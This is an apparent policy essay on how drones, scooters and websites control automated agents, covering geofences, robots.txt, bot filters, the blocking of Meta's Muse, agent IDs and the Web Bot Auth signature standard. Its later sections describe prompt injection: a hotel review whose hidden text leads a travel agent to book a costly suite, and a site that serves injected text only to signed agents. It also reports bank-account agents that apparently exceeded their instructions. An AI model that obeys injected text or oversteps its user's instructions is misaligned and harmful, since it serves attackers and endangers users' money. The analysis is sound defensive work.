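The geofence could have failed to help in at least two ways. One is that the drone's map may have been outdated. DroneXL (2025) explains that a DJI drone received new temporary restrictions only if it was online before the flight. A drone can store permanent boundaries, such as those around airports, for months without problems, but a boundary around a wildfire may be only hours old.

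The collision may instead have happened outside the boundary. Moore reports that the plane's path that day seems to have stayed clear of the restricted areas, but the U.S. Forest Service's *Busy airspace* describes the drone as violating a temporary restriction. If Moore is right, even a perfect geofence based on the FAA's restrictions would not have prevented the collision. The FAA warns drone pilots not to rely solely on temporary restrictions, because some firefighting flights happen without one. The law against interfering with firefighters applies whether or not a restriction is in place.

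Remote ID might not have helped much either, because the drone weighed less than 250 grams and may have been exempt from the requirement, according to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*. The FBI recovered the wreckage, and a prosecutor said the pilot did not admit the drone was his until agents had searched his home.

### Measured compliance

Authorities can rely on Remote ID in place of built-in limits only if most drones broadcast it. ASSURE obtained the FAA's registration figures for April 2025. Of 415,095 registrations for commercial and other non-recreational drones, 207,665 (50%) listed Remote ID equipment, as did 139,166 of the 456,169 registrations for recreational drones (31%).

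These figures are shares of entries in a registry, although *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) presents them as the shares of drones that were broadcasting. Some registered drones no longer fly, and some owners may have the equipment without having listed it. The figures therefore show a large gap in the records, but not how many drones fly without broadcasting. A drone lawyer's count has a similar limitation. Rupprecht Law found that about 62% of the registered aircraft it checked appeared not to comply, but it had picked four makers that it deals with regularly.

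ASSURE researchers also recorded Remote ID broadcasts near several airports between November 2023 and November 2024. At three of these airports, they compared flights in controlled airspace with LAANC approvals for the same place and time. They also checked each flight's height against the LAANC ceiling for its location.

| Airport | Flights detected in controlled airspace | No matching LAANC approval | Flew above the ceiling |
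|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 333 (81%) | 218 (53%) |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 156 (47%) | 161 (48%) |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 255 (68%) | 99 (26%) |
| All three | 1,120 | 744 (66%) | 478 (43%) |

Two-thirds of the flights had no matching approval, but not all of these were illegal. The FAA also approves flights in other ways, such as through individual authorisations, and the researchers had no access to those records. On the other hand, they could detect only drones broadcasting Remote ID, and pilots who follow that rule are probably more likely to follow others. The true rate of unauthorised flying could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the table.

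Most detections were of DJI drones, and DJI's built-in limits were active throughout the study. Many pilots still flew above the FAA's ceilings, partly because DJI's zones did not match the FAA's map.

The Indianapolis closure shows how hard it is to tell from a broadcast whether a drone has permission to fly. The researchers detected two drones in the closed area while the restriction applied. One was well placed to watch over the protected site, and they suspected it belonged to the police. The other had a poor view of the site, so it was less likely to have a security role.

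Even a clear violation leaves little time to respond. Most of the flights in the study lasted less than five minutes, and the sensors rarely picked up a drone from more than a few miles away.

### Slow zones for rental scooters

Cities have used geofences to control rental scooters. Each scooter has a satellite receiver and a mobile connection, and its motor slows when it enters a marked zone. In November 2021, Paris had rental companies limit their scooters to 10 kilometres an hour, half the normal maximum, in about 700 zones. Geofences can also stop riders from ending a hire outside a permitted parking area.

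The accuracy of such a zone depends on how well the scooter can locate itself. According to the US government's GPS programme, smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under an open sky, but tall buildings reduce that accuracy by blocking and reflecting the signals. An error of 5 metres matters little in a large park, but on a street where the pavement is 2 metres wide, it means the scooter can't reliably detect whether it is on the pavement or the road.

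Delay adds to the error. A scooter at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 5.6 metres a second, so if the system takes two seconds to react, the scooter is already about 11 metres inside the zone. A city can allow for this by drawing the zone larger than the area it wants to protect, but it will then slow some riders outside that area.

### Who draws the boundary and who controls the vehicle

Paris had a lot of power over its scooter companies. It had licensed only three, which owned the vehicles and needed the city's permission to stay in business. The city ended scooter rental in 2023, after a public vote.

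The FAA's position was much weaker. It drew the boundaries, but DJI wrote the software and customers owned the drones. Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* points out that the agency does not require manufacturers to keep drones out of no-fly zones. DJI could therefore remove its limits without the FAA's consent, while every legal restriction stayed in place.

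The FAA could try to make built-in limits compulsory. Manufacturers could then no longer withdraw them at will, but the limits would still affect only the vehicles that carry them. The slow zones in Paris had no effect on privately owned scooters, and a rule for new drones would not automatically apply to those already in use.

Removing a limit can also cause trouble if people believe it is still there. In December 2025 the lawyer for a man who had broken a temporary flight restriction told a court in Portland, Oregon, that his client had believed his Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area (Haub 2025, *Sentencing Letter*). The claim may be self-serving, since it was part of a plea for leniency, but the belief would have been reasonable for anyone who had learned to fly a DJI drone before 2025.

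### Careless pilots and determined ones

Built-in limits are most useful against people who don't know the rules or aren't paying attention. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that a 26-year-old who was trying to film a church in Houston now faces charges. This pilot may have been one of those people. If the drone won't take off, such a pilot learns of the mistake immediately and without harm. A warning helps too, but only if the pilot reads it and takes it seriously.

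Inside Unmanned Systems' *13 Days in May* gives some direct evidence of flights that a geofence prevented. Researchers from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tracked DJI drones and found that DJI's geofence stopped two flights from taking off, or 1.0% of the total, which implies about 200 flights in all. Another 6.3% took place inside restricted zones, about six for every flight the geofence stopped, though some of these may have had permission. The count leaves out pilots who saw the zone on their app and never tried to fly, so it probably understates the geofence's effect.

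Warnings alone do little against pilots who are prepared to ignore them. One man flew over baseball's 2025 All-Star Game even though his controller displayed warnings about the restriction, according to prosecutors cited by DroneDJ (2025). His drone was unregistered and he had no pilot certificate. Another man photographed a Space Force base at Cape Canaveral and told officials that he had received no alerts, but DroneXL (2025) reports that his drone's logs contained several. The logs were useful as evidence afterwards.

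Website owners also post boundaries, usually in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. Like a drone warning, it works only if the visitor chooses to obey.

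## How websites admit and block agents today

Site operators' methods for controlling automated visitors range in strength from posted rules, which work only if visitors choose to follow them, to separate interfaces where software can take only the actions the operator has provided. Stronger methods usually reveal more about the visitor, but no common method reliably shows what a user told an agent to do.

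### Posted rules

A website's robots.txt file, kept at a standard address, can set different rules for different automated visitors. It identifies each visitor by its "user agent", a short text label that software sends with each request. An airline could, for example, close its booking pages only to ChatGPT-User, a label OpenAI uses when its assistant fetches pages.

Ignoring robots.txt is bad etiquette but not illegal, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission*. The file also doesn't identify visitors to the site operator. Server logs may show that a visitor identifying itself as ChatGPT-User fetched a page the file disallows, but that visitor could be using a false name.

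*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how websites try to keep AI crawlers out, distinguishes crawlers that collect training data from those that fetch material for an assistant and those that supply an AI search engine. The largest AI companies give each type a different name, so a publisher can refuse the training crawlers and still appear in AI search.

Robots.txt is less useful against an agent that has no user agent of its own. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that when Amazon wanted to keep out Muse in September 2026, it had no user agent to list in the file. Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead.

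Terms of service can cover much more than page addresses, including who may use the site and what they may do there. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves by including a piece of text in their web requests (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). But Amazon can't use these terms to detect agents. Terms are most useful once a site operator has found a breach some other way, because they give it grounds to close an account or complain to the agent's operator. Courts may or may not enforce them.

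### Measurements of robots.txt

Reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt far more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites disallowed 15.5 AI user agents on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one. An AI company that obeyed every file could therefore lose access to much of the reputable press while still being allowed to crawl nearly all of the misinformation.

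These figures show what publishers asked for. To find out which sites enforce a refusal, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested the 10,000 most popular websites by sending requests with a human visitor's user agent and with an AI crawler's. About 14% of the sites, or roughly 1,400, allowed the first and blocked the second. Only 2% of those, about 28 sites, had matching restrictions in robots.txt.

On nearly all of these sites, a crawler that obeyed robots.txt would thus have been blocked even though the file had no rule against it. One likely reason is that many owners leave blocking to an intermediary. About 20% of the 10,000 sites used Cloudflare, whose option to block AI crawlers covered 17 AI-related user agents in October 2024. Owners could turn on this option without editing robots.txt. The test may also have wrongly counted some sites as blocking the real crawler, because sites that check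 where requests come from would have refused the researchers' imitation.

Evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is less clear. Columbia Journalism Review mentions several investigations suggesting that some AI companies ignore it, and cases in which AI crawlers used almost all of a website's bandwidth. Measuring compliance also requires identifying the visitors. A site operator can check whether a crawler that gives its name stays off the closed pages, but can't attribute visits from unnamed crawlers. Companies that disclose their crawlers are probably also more inclined to follow the rules, so a rate based on named crawlers likely overstates compliance among automated visitors as a whole.

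Whether operators identify their agents depends on their interests. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), some large platforms identify themselves because they value reliable access more than anonymity, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business cryptographically sign requests from their platforms. Others don't identify themselves because they expect to be blocked, want anonymity or are acting for individual users. Personal agents fall into the last group, so their operators may have a reason to stay anonymous even if they mean no harm.

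### Inference from address and behaviour

When a visitor does not identify itself, a site's filtering software can still combine several signals to estimate whether a program is driving the visit. Every request comes from a network address and usually sets up an encrypted connection, whose technical details differ between programs. The request may also include a user agent or login credentials, and the server can record the time and its own location.

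Site operators can't count the people behind an address, so they have to guess when they set request limits. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows each visitor 10 requests a second and receives 100 a second from one address. The requests could come from one program exceeding the limit or from ten people sharing a connection. If the operator concludes that the connection is shared, it may raise the limit for that address to 100.

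Websites have more trouble blocking an abusive user when agents run in the cloud. In July 2025 most agents used a browser on the agent operator's machines, according to Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation about the company's bot-detection service. Requests from many users then arrive mixed together, and one abusive user can damage the reputation of them all. Google wanted a way to tell users apart by pseudonym, without learning who they were, so that a site could block only the abuser.

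According to the presentation, ordinary agents also trigger these filters because automation has long gone together with abuse. Much of the filtering effort therefore goes into detecting automation, and agents are "guilty by association". But the signals show at most that a program is operating the site. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant booking concert tickets for someone and that person booking them by hand.

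A site operator also can't see what happens to a page after sending it. An agent may summarise an article for one reader, or an AI company may use it to train a model that serves a million people. Some people browse in ways a filter doesn't expect, such as with a screen reader or through a shared security service that their employer uses for all staff traffic.

### What a filter's mistakes add up to

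Even an accurate filter can stop a lot of people. For example, a shop's website might get 1,000,000 visits, 5% of them by agents, and use a filter that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. In this example, 2% of the agents are malicious, and the filter also catches 90% of these.

| Visitors | Visits | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 950,000 | 9,500 | 940,500 |
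| Harmless agents | 49,000 | 44,100 | 4,900 |
| Malicious agents | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 54,500 | 945,500 |

The filter stops 45,000 agents and 9,500 people, so about 17% of those it stops are human. The human share is this high, even with an error rate of 1%, because the shop has 19 times as many human visits as agent visits. If agents made only 1% of the visits, the same filter would stop 9,000 agents and 9,900 people, so more than half of those stopped would be human. If agents made 20% of the visits, the human share would be about 4%.

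The filter looks for automation, so it is much worse at identifying malicious visitors. Of the 54,500 visits it stops, 900 come from malicious agents, which is less than 2%. For each malicious agent, the shop also turns away 49 harmless agents and 10 or 11 people.

Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what the malicious visits would have cost. Suppose each mistaken refusal costs the shop $5 in lost profit, or $268,000 in total. If a malicious agent does $50 of damage on average, the filter prevents only $45,000 of harm, and the shop would do better without it. At a bank where each malicious visit would cost $5,000, the same filter would prevent $4.5 million of harm. A bank can therefore reasonably accept a rate of false alarms that would cost a shop more than the filter saves.

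The shop could instead choose a more lenient setting, which catches 60% of agents and flags 0.1% of people. It would stop only 950 people, but 20,000 agents would get through, 400 of them malicious. The number of malicious agents getting through would probably be higher in practice, since the people who run them have the most reason to avoid detection.

### Challenges

A site operator that is unsure about a visitor can set a test, such as a picture puzzle, before letting the visit continue. People flagged by mistake can then still get in. If 95% of the 9,500 people in the example pass the test, the shop loses only 475 of them, though it wastes some of everyone else's time. The operator learns only that the visitor passed a test at that moment, not who the visitor is, what they want or who will control the rest of the visit.

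Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare has supported since 2019, lets a visitor reuse the result of such a check. After the visitor passes, their software receives tokens and can present one to a site instead of solving a new puzzle. The cryptography prevents the site from linking the token to earlier visits, so the site operator learns little more than that an issuer it trusts has vouched for the visitor.

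This privacy limits the operator's control. If a visitor receives 100 tokens and begins to misbehave after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Cloudflare also warns that operators could use similar tokens to demand proof of other things, such as a device from an approved manufacturer, which would shut out people with older devices.

A challenge can also stop an agent that the site operator has agreed to admit. Meta made deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers to let Muse shop on their sites, as Slashdot reports. *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Parvez's article, reports that Muse still ran into verification checks at Walmart, which said it had not designed them to block the assistant. Some users also had trouble checking out there (Owen, 2026, *What websites blocking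 AI agents means for your work*). Walmart's agreement to admit Muse was of little use unless the site's filters could recognise Muse and let it through.

### Account login

A login connects a visit to an account, with its purchase history, stored payment details and accepted terms. The operator can limit what each account may do and close it after abuse. But the login doesn't show who is using the account.

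In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that major US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The customers had let the agents use their credentials, but some agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions, and some had contacted the banks' call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which relied on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

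To detect that software is using an account, a bank has to rely on the same signals and guesses it would use for an anonymous visitor. It then has to work out whether the software is staying within its role, usually without knowing the customer's instructions.

Requiring a login also has drawbacks for people who only want to read. Cloudflare expects that if current filters become less effective, more sites will demand an account before showing anything. Readers would no longer be able to open free articles on those sites without registering, and the sites would have a record of what each person reads.

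### Separate entrances for machines

A site operator can also build an interface specifically for software, for example with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The operator decides which tools to offer and what each can do.

The brokerage Charles Schwab began testing such an interface in October 2026. In the first phase, traders could connect one AI model, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). Schwab handles the authentication itself and does not let the model move money out of or between accounts. Schwab can leave transfers out of the interface, whereas on the ordinary website an agent with the customer's password might press any button the customer can, and Schwab would have to detect a forbidden transfer in time to stop it.

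Other firms set different limits. Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades if the user approves them, but doesn't let the assistants make payments or withdrawals, according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. The US brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that outside agents could trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. PayPal, Google and Amazon have launched protocols that let agents buy things online for users, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*.

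An interface of this kind can give the operator a clear record of which account connected and what the agent requested, but the record doesn't show whether the request matches the user's wishes. If a customer asks an agent to sell half of a holding and the agent misunderstands and sells all of it, the brokerage receives a valid order. The limits also apply only to agents that use the interface, so Schwab still has to keep other agents from logging in through the website.

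### The refusals of autumn 2026

Meta launched its AI assistant Muse in the US in early September 2026, and people downloaded it more than 730,000 times within five days. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse altogether. Amazon then blocked Muse and notified users late on Sunday 20 September.

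Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. It complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent when buying things and could look at account pages and past purchases if the user asked. According to a description Deutscher quotes, Amazon sees this as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts".

To guard against misuse, Meta built a second AI agent, Sentinel, which reviews sensitive actions such as purchases and prevents Muse from directly accessing card numbers and passwords. Sentinel may reduce the risk to customers, but Amazon has to rely on Meta's assurance that it works, and it doesn't help Amazon recognise Muse. If Muse began to identify itself, that would address Amazon's complaint about disclosure. Amazon might still block it, because the company also maintained that shopping agents should respect a site's decision on whether to take part.

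The banks objected mainly to shared passwords. On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not admit every outside agent, because of the risk to clients and the bank. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said some agents transferred money by using shared credentials and reading information off the screen, which he called unsafe. He warned that customers who share their credentials could be liable for what the agent does.

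JPMorgan does accept some outside software. A spokesperson told Hong that the bank supports data sharing through "open banking" providers, which pass on account data with the customer's authorisation. Muse uses one such provider, Plaid, to get users' balances and transactions. The bank therefore objects to how an agent connects and what the connection allows, since a view-only connection doesn't let an agent transfer money.

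Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on 15 October that his firm was blocking agents that tried to log in for clients. Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that Wurster told a conference two weeks later that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. Wurster took this as a sign that few clients want to hand over their credentials. He may be right, but Schwab can count only the attempts it detects.

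Yelp said it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. eBay prohibits agents from buying for users without its authorisation.

It is less clear whether Delta was blocking agents on purpose. According to InternetUA, the airline said only that it has no system for bookings through outside agents, and did not confirm that it was blocking them deliberately. Users also reported that their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and the site of the railway Amtrak, according to Slashdot. Those sites may have adopted a new policy or just a stricter filter, and a user whose agent fails can't easily tell which.

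Meta answered publicly, "Turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it." That is often true, but site operators can act on this only if they can tell that an agent has a customer behind it. Meta and Sierra, which makes AI for customer service, are developing Poppy, a protocol through which a personal agent would identify itself to a business and get the customer's permission.

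## What an agent identifier proves

A protocol such as Poppy helps a site operator only if the name an agent gives is hard to fake and useful to know. In 2024, two years before Muse, researchers were proposing identifiers for AI systems that would contain much more than a name.

### IDs for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two customers of the same assistant would have different IDs, because one session can malfunction or be taken over by an attacker while the other works normally. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes, meaning any information that could help others decide how to deal with the agent. The paper suggests starting with a description of the system, a record of past incidents involving it, and links to any instances that it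 created or that created it.

In one scenario, a recommendation agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. A forum can already cancel the agent's access token or block its network address, but the agent can keep spamming other forums. If the agent had an ID, every forum could report that same ID to the company running the agent, which could then find and shut down that one session.

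In another scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links between IDs to the original agent and its user. Police might be able to trace the calls through network addresses anyway, in which case IDs would only save time. A scammer could also choose an AI company that issues no IDs, unless the phone company requires an ID.

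IDs could also carry the certificates that Chan and colleagues propose in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A site could require these certificates before admitting an agent. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles sensitive information. The paper also considers how to link an agent to a legally responsible person or company. The name would not have to be public, because an intermediary could hold it and disclose it when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

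Cryptography can show that a particular company wrote an agent's ID, that nobody altered it in transit and that it belongs to the agent presenting it, but not that its contents are correct. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. Users could also lend their IDs, or use them to buy something for somebody else, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. The proposals acknowledge these limits, and the 2024 paper therefore recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. It suggested that services slow down agents without IDs but still let them in.

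By 2026 there were many more ways to give an agent credentials, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that none of them shows what the agent will do next. Suppose a travel assistant reads a hotel review containing hidden text that tells it to book the most expensive suite. If it obeys, it is working for whoever wrote the review, but its credentials are still valid and it passes every check. An operator can also run hundreds of copies of an agent on one credential. Special hardware can tie a credential to one running copy, which makes cloning harder but not impossible.

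Many companies do not yet face these problems because they do not give agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, so their records could not show which agent had done what.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Large companies have begun to use a much simpler identifier called Web Bot Auth. Under this draft internet standard, automated clients sign their web requests so that a site can verify where they come from. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is preparing it. The version of 1 September 2026 is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google.

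The method relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures but not to make new ones. Operators usually publish this key in a file called a directory, at a fixed address on their own domain.

Suppose a travel assistant run from the domain agent.example looks up fares on airline.example at 10:00. It adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request.

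| Header | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address agent.example, where the site can find the keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of what the signature covers (the name airline.example and the Signature-Agent header), the start time 10:00, the expiry time 13:05, a fingerprint of the key, and the label "web-bot-auth" |
| Signature | The signature itself, a long string of characters |

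To make the signature, the agent writes out the covered items and the details in the second header as a short text, then signs that text with the private key.

When the request arrives, the airline's server reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the directory from agent.example over an encrypted connection. It uses the fingerprint to pick the key. It rebuilds the short text from the request it received and uses the key to check the signature against that text. If anyone has changed a covered item, the rebuilt text differs from the signed one and the check fails. The server keeps a copy of the directory so it doesn't have to fetch the keys again for the assistant's next request.

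Unlike giving every site its own password, this method requires no earlier contact between the airline and the assistant's operator. But the airline's server has to fetch data from an address chosen by a stranger. A hostile visitor could direct it to an enormous file or to a machine on the airline's internal network, so Meunier and Major recommend limiting the size, duration and destination of these fetches.

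The server must also look for the key under the address in the request, not among all the keys it has stored. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key at its own address, wait for the airline to store it, and then sign requests with that key while naming agent.example. The airline would blame agent.example, which could not stop the impostor because the server would never consult agent.example's directory.

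A check can also end without an answer, for example if the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than forged, and to fall back on their existing methods for handling bots.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The signature in the example covers the airline's name but not the page, the type of request or anything the assistant submits. That is the minimum the draft requires. Someone who copies the three headers at 10:30, perhaps from an intermediary's logs, could attach them to a different request to the same airline, such as a booking form submitted at noon, and the signature would still pass. The copied headers don't include the customer's login, but the airline would attribute the request to agent.example. The signature expires at 13:05. It never works at another airline because the site's name would not match.

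The three-hour window comes from the draft's sample request. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. A shorter window reduces the risk but causes more failures when two computers' clocks disagree. An agent can also sign the type of request and the page address, so a signature for viewing fares would not work on the booking page. To protect the contents of a form, the agent must also sign a digest, a short code computed from those contents.

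None of this prevents someone from repeating an identical request. To stop this, the agent can include a number it uses only once, and the site can reject any number it has seen before. The site's servers must then share a record of used numbers, and the draft lets each site decide whether this is worth the effort.

An operator can replace its keys without losing its identity, because the identifier is the address, not the key. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one, switches to it, and later removes the old one. Sites that recognised agent.example before the change still recognise it afterwards.

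The same procedure works less well when a key is stolen. The operator can delete the key from its directory but can't alert the sites that have stored it, so each site keeps accepting the key until its copy of the directory expires. In the draft's example, that takes up to a day. Sites also can't discard their copies whenever the directory is unreachable, because a brief outage at agent.example would then stop them from recognising its agents.

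### What a valid signature leaves open

If the check succeeds, the airline knows that someone with a key published at agent.example signed the covered parts of the request. This improves on the user agent string, which any software can copy. A site operator can use the address to limit or block requests, group its logs, and tell whether a visitor is the same one it dealt with last week. It could also measure more reliably whether a named crawler obeys robots.txt.

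According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. An impostor could register agent-official.example, publish keys there and sign every request correctly. The airline would know the requests came from that domain, but would need other evidence to learn that the domain is unrelated to the assistant its customers use.

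A signature also doesn't prove that the user gave permission. The draft leaves authorisation and delegation to other standards. In one example, a user's agent sends a request to an airline through a browser run by another company, and both the agent and the browser sign it. The airline can tell that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

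Web Bot Auth is also less precise than the IDs that researchers proposed. If one of the assistant's 10,000 users uses it to hoard seats, the airline sees agent.example on every user's requests. The airline can complain to the operator or block all 10,000 users. An operator could use separate keys and addresses for separate agents, but Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person, because sites could then use it to track that person.

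The standard applies only to agents that choose to sign. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes several tasks from the group's scope, including authenticating end users, assigning reputations to bots, and distinguishing people from bots that don't take part. The charter scheduled the technical specification to go to the IETF's leadership for review in April 2026, but it was still a working draft in September.

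Companies have begun adopting Web Bot Auth before the standard is finished. Google is testing it with some of its AI agents, according to the company's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, though Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* notes that even those agents don't sign every request. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome found Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October. Few of Muse's requests carried a signature by the end of that month.

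In Meunier and Major's view, a missing signature is not evidence about the sender. People's browsers don't sign requests, so a site operator can't conclude from an unsigned request that an agent is hiding. The sender may still be an agent, because some agents work inside the customer's own browser, as Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent*.

### Identifiers that are cheap to replace

An operator that has ruined the reputation of one address can abandon it and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Number plates and drones' Remote ID broadcasts are also meant to make vehicles traceable, but they are harder to discard.

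| | Number plate | Remote ID | Web Bot Auth address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the identifier | A public authority | The maker, which sets the serial number; the owner registers it | The agent operator |
| Who is on record | The registered keeper | The registered owner | Nobody, as far as the protocol is concerned |
| How to get a new one | Apply to the authority, or get another car | Get another drone or broadcast module | Set up another address |
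| Going without | Illegal, and easy to see | Illegal for most drones, but harder to notice | Allowed, and normal |

Part of the difference is that a driver who wants to escape a bad record can't make a new car in a few minutes. The official record probably matters more, because a keeper who gets a new plate is still the same person in the authority's files, and unpaid fines and driving bans carry over. Drivers also can't avoid the system by removing the plate, because a car without one attracts attention.

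Remote ID is easier to abandon than a license plate, because a pilot can switch to a drone that doesn't broadcast and few people nearby would notice. A Web Bot Auth identifier is even easier to abandon, but its signature is harder to fake than Remote ID's unsigned message, so it is better evidence that the identifier is genuine.

A site operator can make an address costly to abandon by treating newcomers worse than visitors with a good record. Suppose full access to a ticket site is worth $500 a month more to an agent operator than the restricted access that newcomers get for their first three months. A new domain costs $10. An operator that cheats, loses its standing and starts again gives up 3 × $500 + $10 = $1,510. That would deter a fraud worth $200, but not one worth $5,000. If the site restricted newcomers for a year instead, starting again would cost $6,010, which would deter the larger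 fraud too.

Honest newcomers would also lose $6,000 each in their first year, which a large company could absorb but a small developer perhaps could not. The penalty works only if the cheat would do worse without signing. If unsigned visitors can buy tickets freely, because most of them are people, the cheat has no reason to build a new record.

So the identifier most influences operators that expect to return and have a lot to lose. Meta would not give up the address it uses to sign for Muse just to get away with a few bad purchases. But Meta is easy to find even without a signature, unlike a fraudster who needs only one afternoon on a site.

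### Registries and signed-agent programmes

A new site operator has no record of its own, so it may want to rely on someone else's list. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a format for such lists. The registry would be a plain list of web addresses, each leading to a "card" on which an agent's operator describes the agent. The card can include a name, a contact address, the purpose of the visits, the expected number of requests, and the parts of robots.txt that the agent follows. It can also indicate whether a user triggers the visits or the agent crawls on its own.

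A contact address alone could save a site operator a lot of trouble when an agent malfunctions. But agent operators write their own cards, and nearly every entry is optional. Nobody has to check that an agent that claims to respect robots.txt does so. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may also list details that belong to others. Anybody can run a registry, even as a file in a public code repository, so its value depends on how carefully its owner decides which agents to include. An owner that removes an agent can notify the sites using the registry, which should then confirm the removal by downloading the registry again. Sites can learn about a bad agent sooner this way than by waiting for its operator to delete a key.

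In August 2025, Cloudflare introduced a category called "signed agents". Lee describes these as agents that users generally direct and whose requests carry Web Bot Auth signatures that Cloudflare has checked. They must also comply with Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form, and Cloudflare lists the accepted agents and their traffic patterns in a public directory. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

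Browserbase and Anchor Browser provide browsers that other companies' agents use, and the browser platform signs those agents' requests. A site that admits Browserbase therefore admits agents built by many of its customers, whom the site hasn't examined. Sites can distinguish a particular service if it has its own signature. Cloudflare's remote browser, for example, doesn't qualify for the company's stricter "verified bots" list, because its users decide where it goes. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on that browser but does qualify, because Cloudflare directs it and it signs with its own key.

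Filtering companies can admit agents they recognize without each site making a separate decision. AWS (2025) announced that its web application firewall automatically allows verified AI agent traffic. A signature doesn't show that an agent is benign, so the safety of such a default depends on what else the filtering company checks.

Website certification shows how such checks can fail. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, awarded seals to sites after supposedly verifying their privacy policies. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that it often did no checking, and that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A seal is most valuable to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, so a careless certifier attracts untrustworthy sites. A list of agents could become unreliable in the same way if its owner earned money from each entry and lost little when an agent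 misbehaved. Chan and colleagues suggest outside oversight of certifiers and openness about their methods.

A strict list also has a drawback, because it can exclude agents for lack of paperwork. Otsuka and colleagues argue that large companies have staff and systems to manage credentials while hobbyists and open-source projects often do not, so the requirement partly sorts agents by their operators' resources. Some of those excluded will use unmonitored channels instead. A free service that issues credentials automatically could help, and the 2024 proposal cites Let's Encrypt, which did this for website encryption. But operators can easily discard a credential that anyone can get for free in a minute.

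### Targeting agents that identify themselves

A site that can recognise an agent can also treat it differently from other visitors. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their protocol, and much of this is harmless. For example, a shop might send agents a plain page with prices and stock levels but no pictures.

A malicious site could use the same information for prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and mistake it for instructions. If an attacker has found wording that works on one assistant, the site can include it only in pages sent to visitors with that assistant's signature. People and security companies' scanners would see a normal page. A site can already guess which agent is visiting from its user agent and behaviour, but a signature makes the guess certain, so the attacker wastes fewer attempts and leaves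 less evidence.

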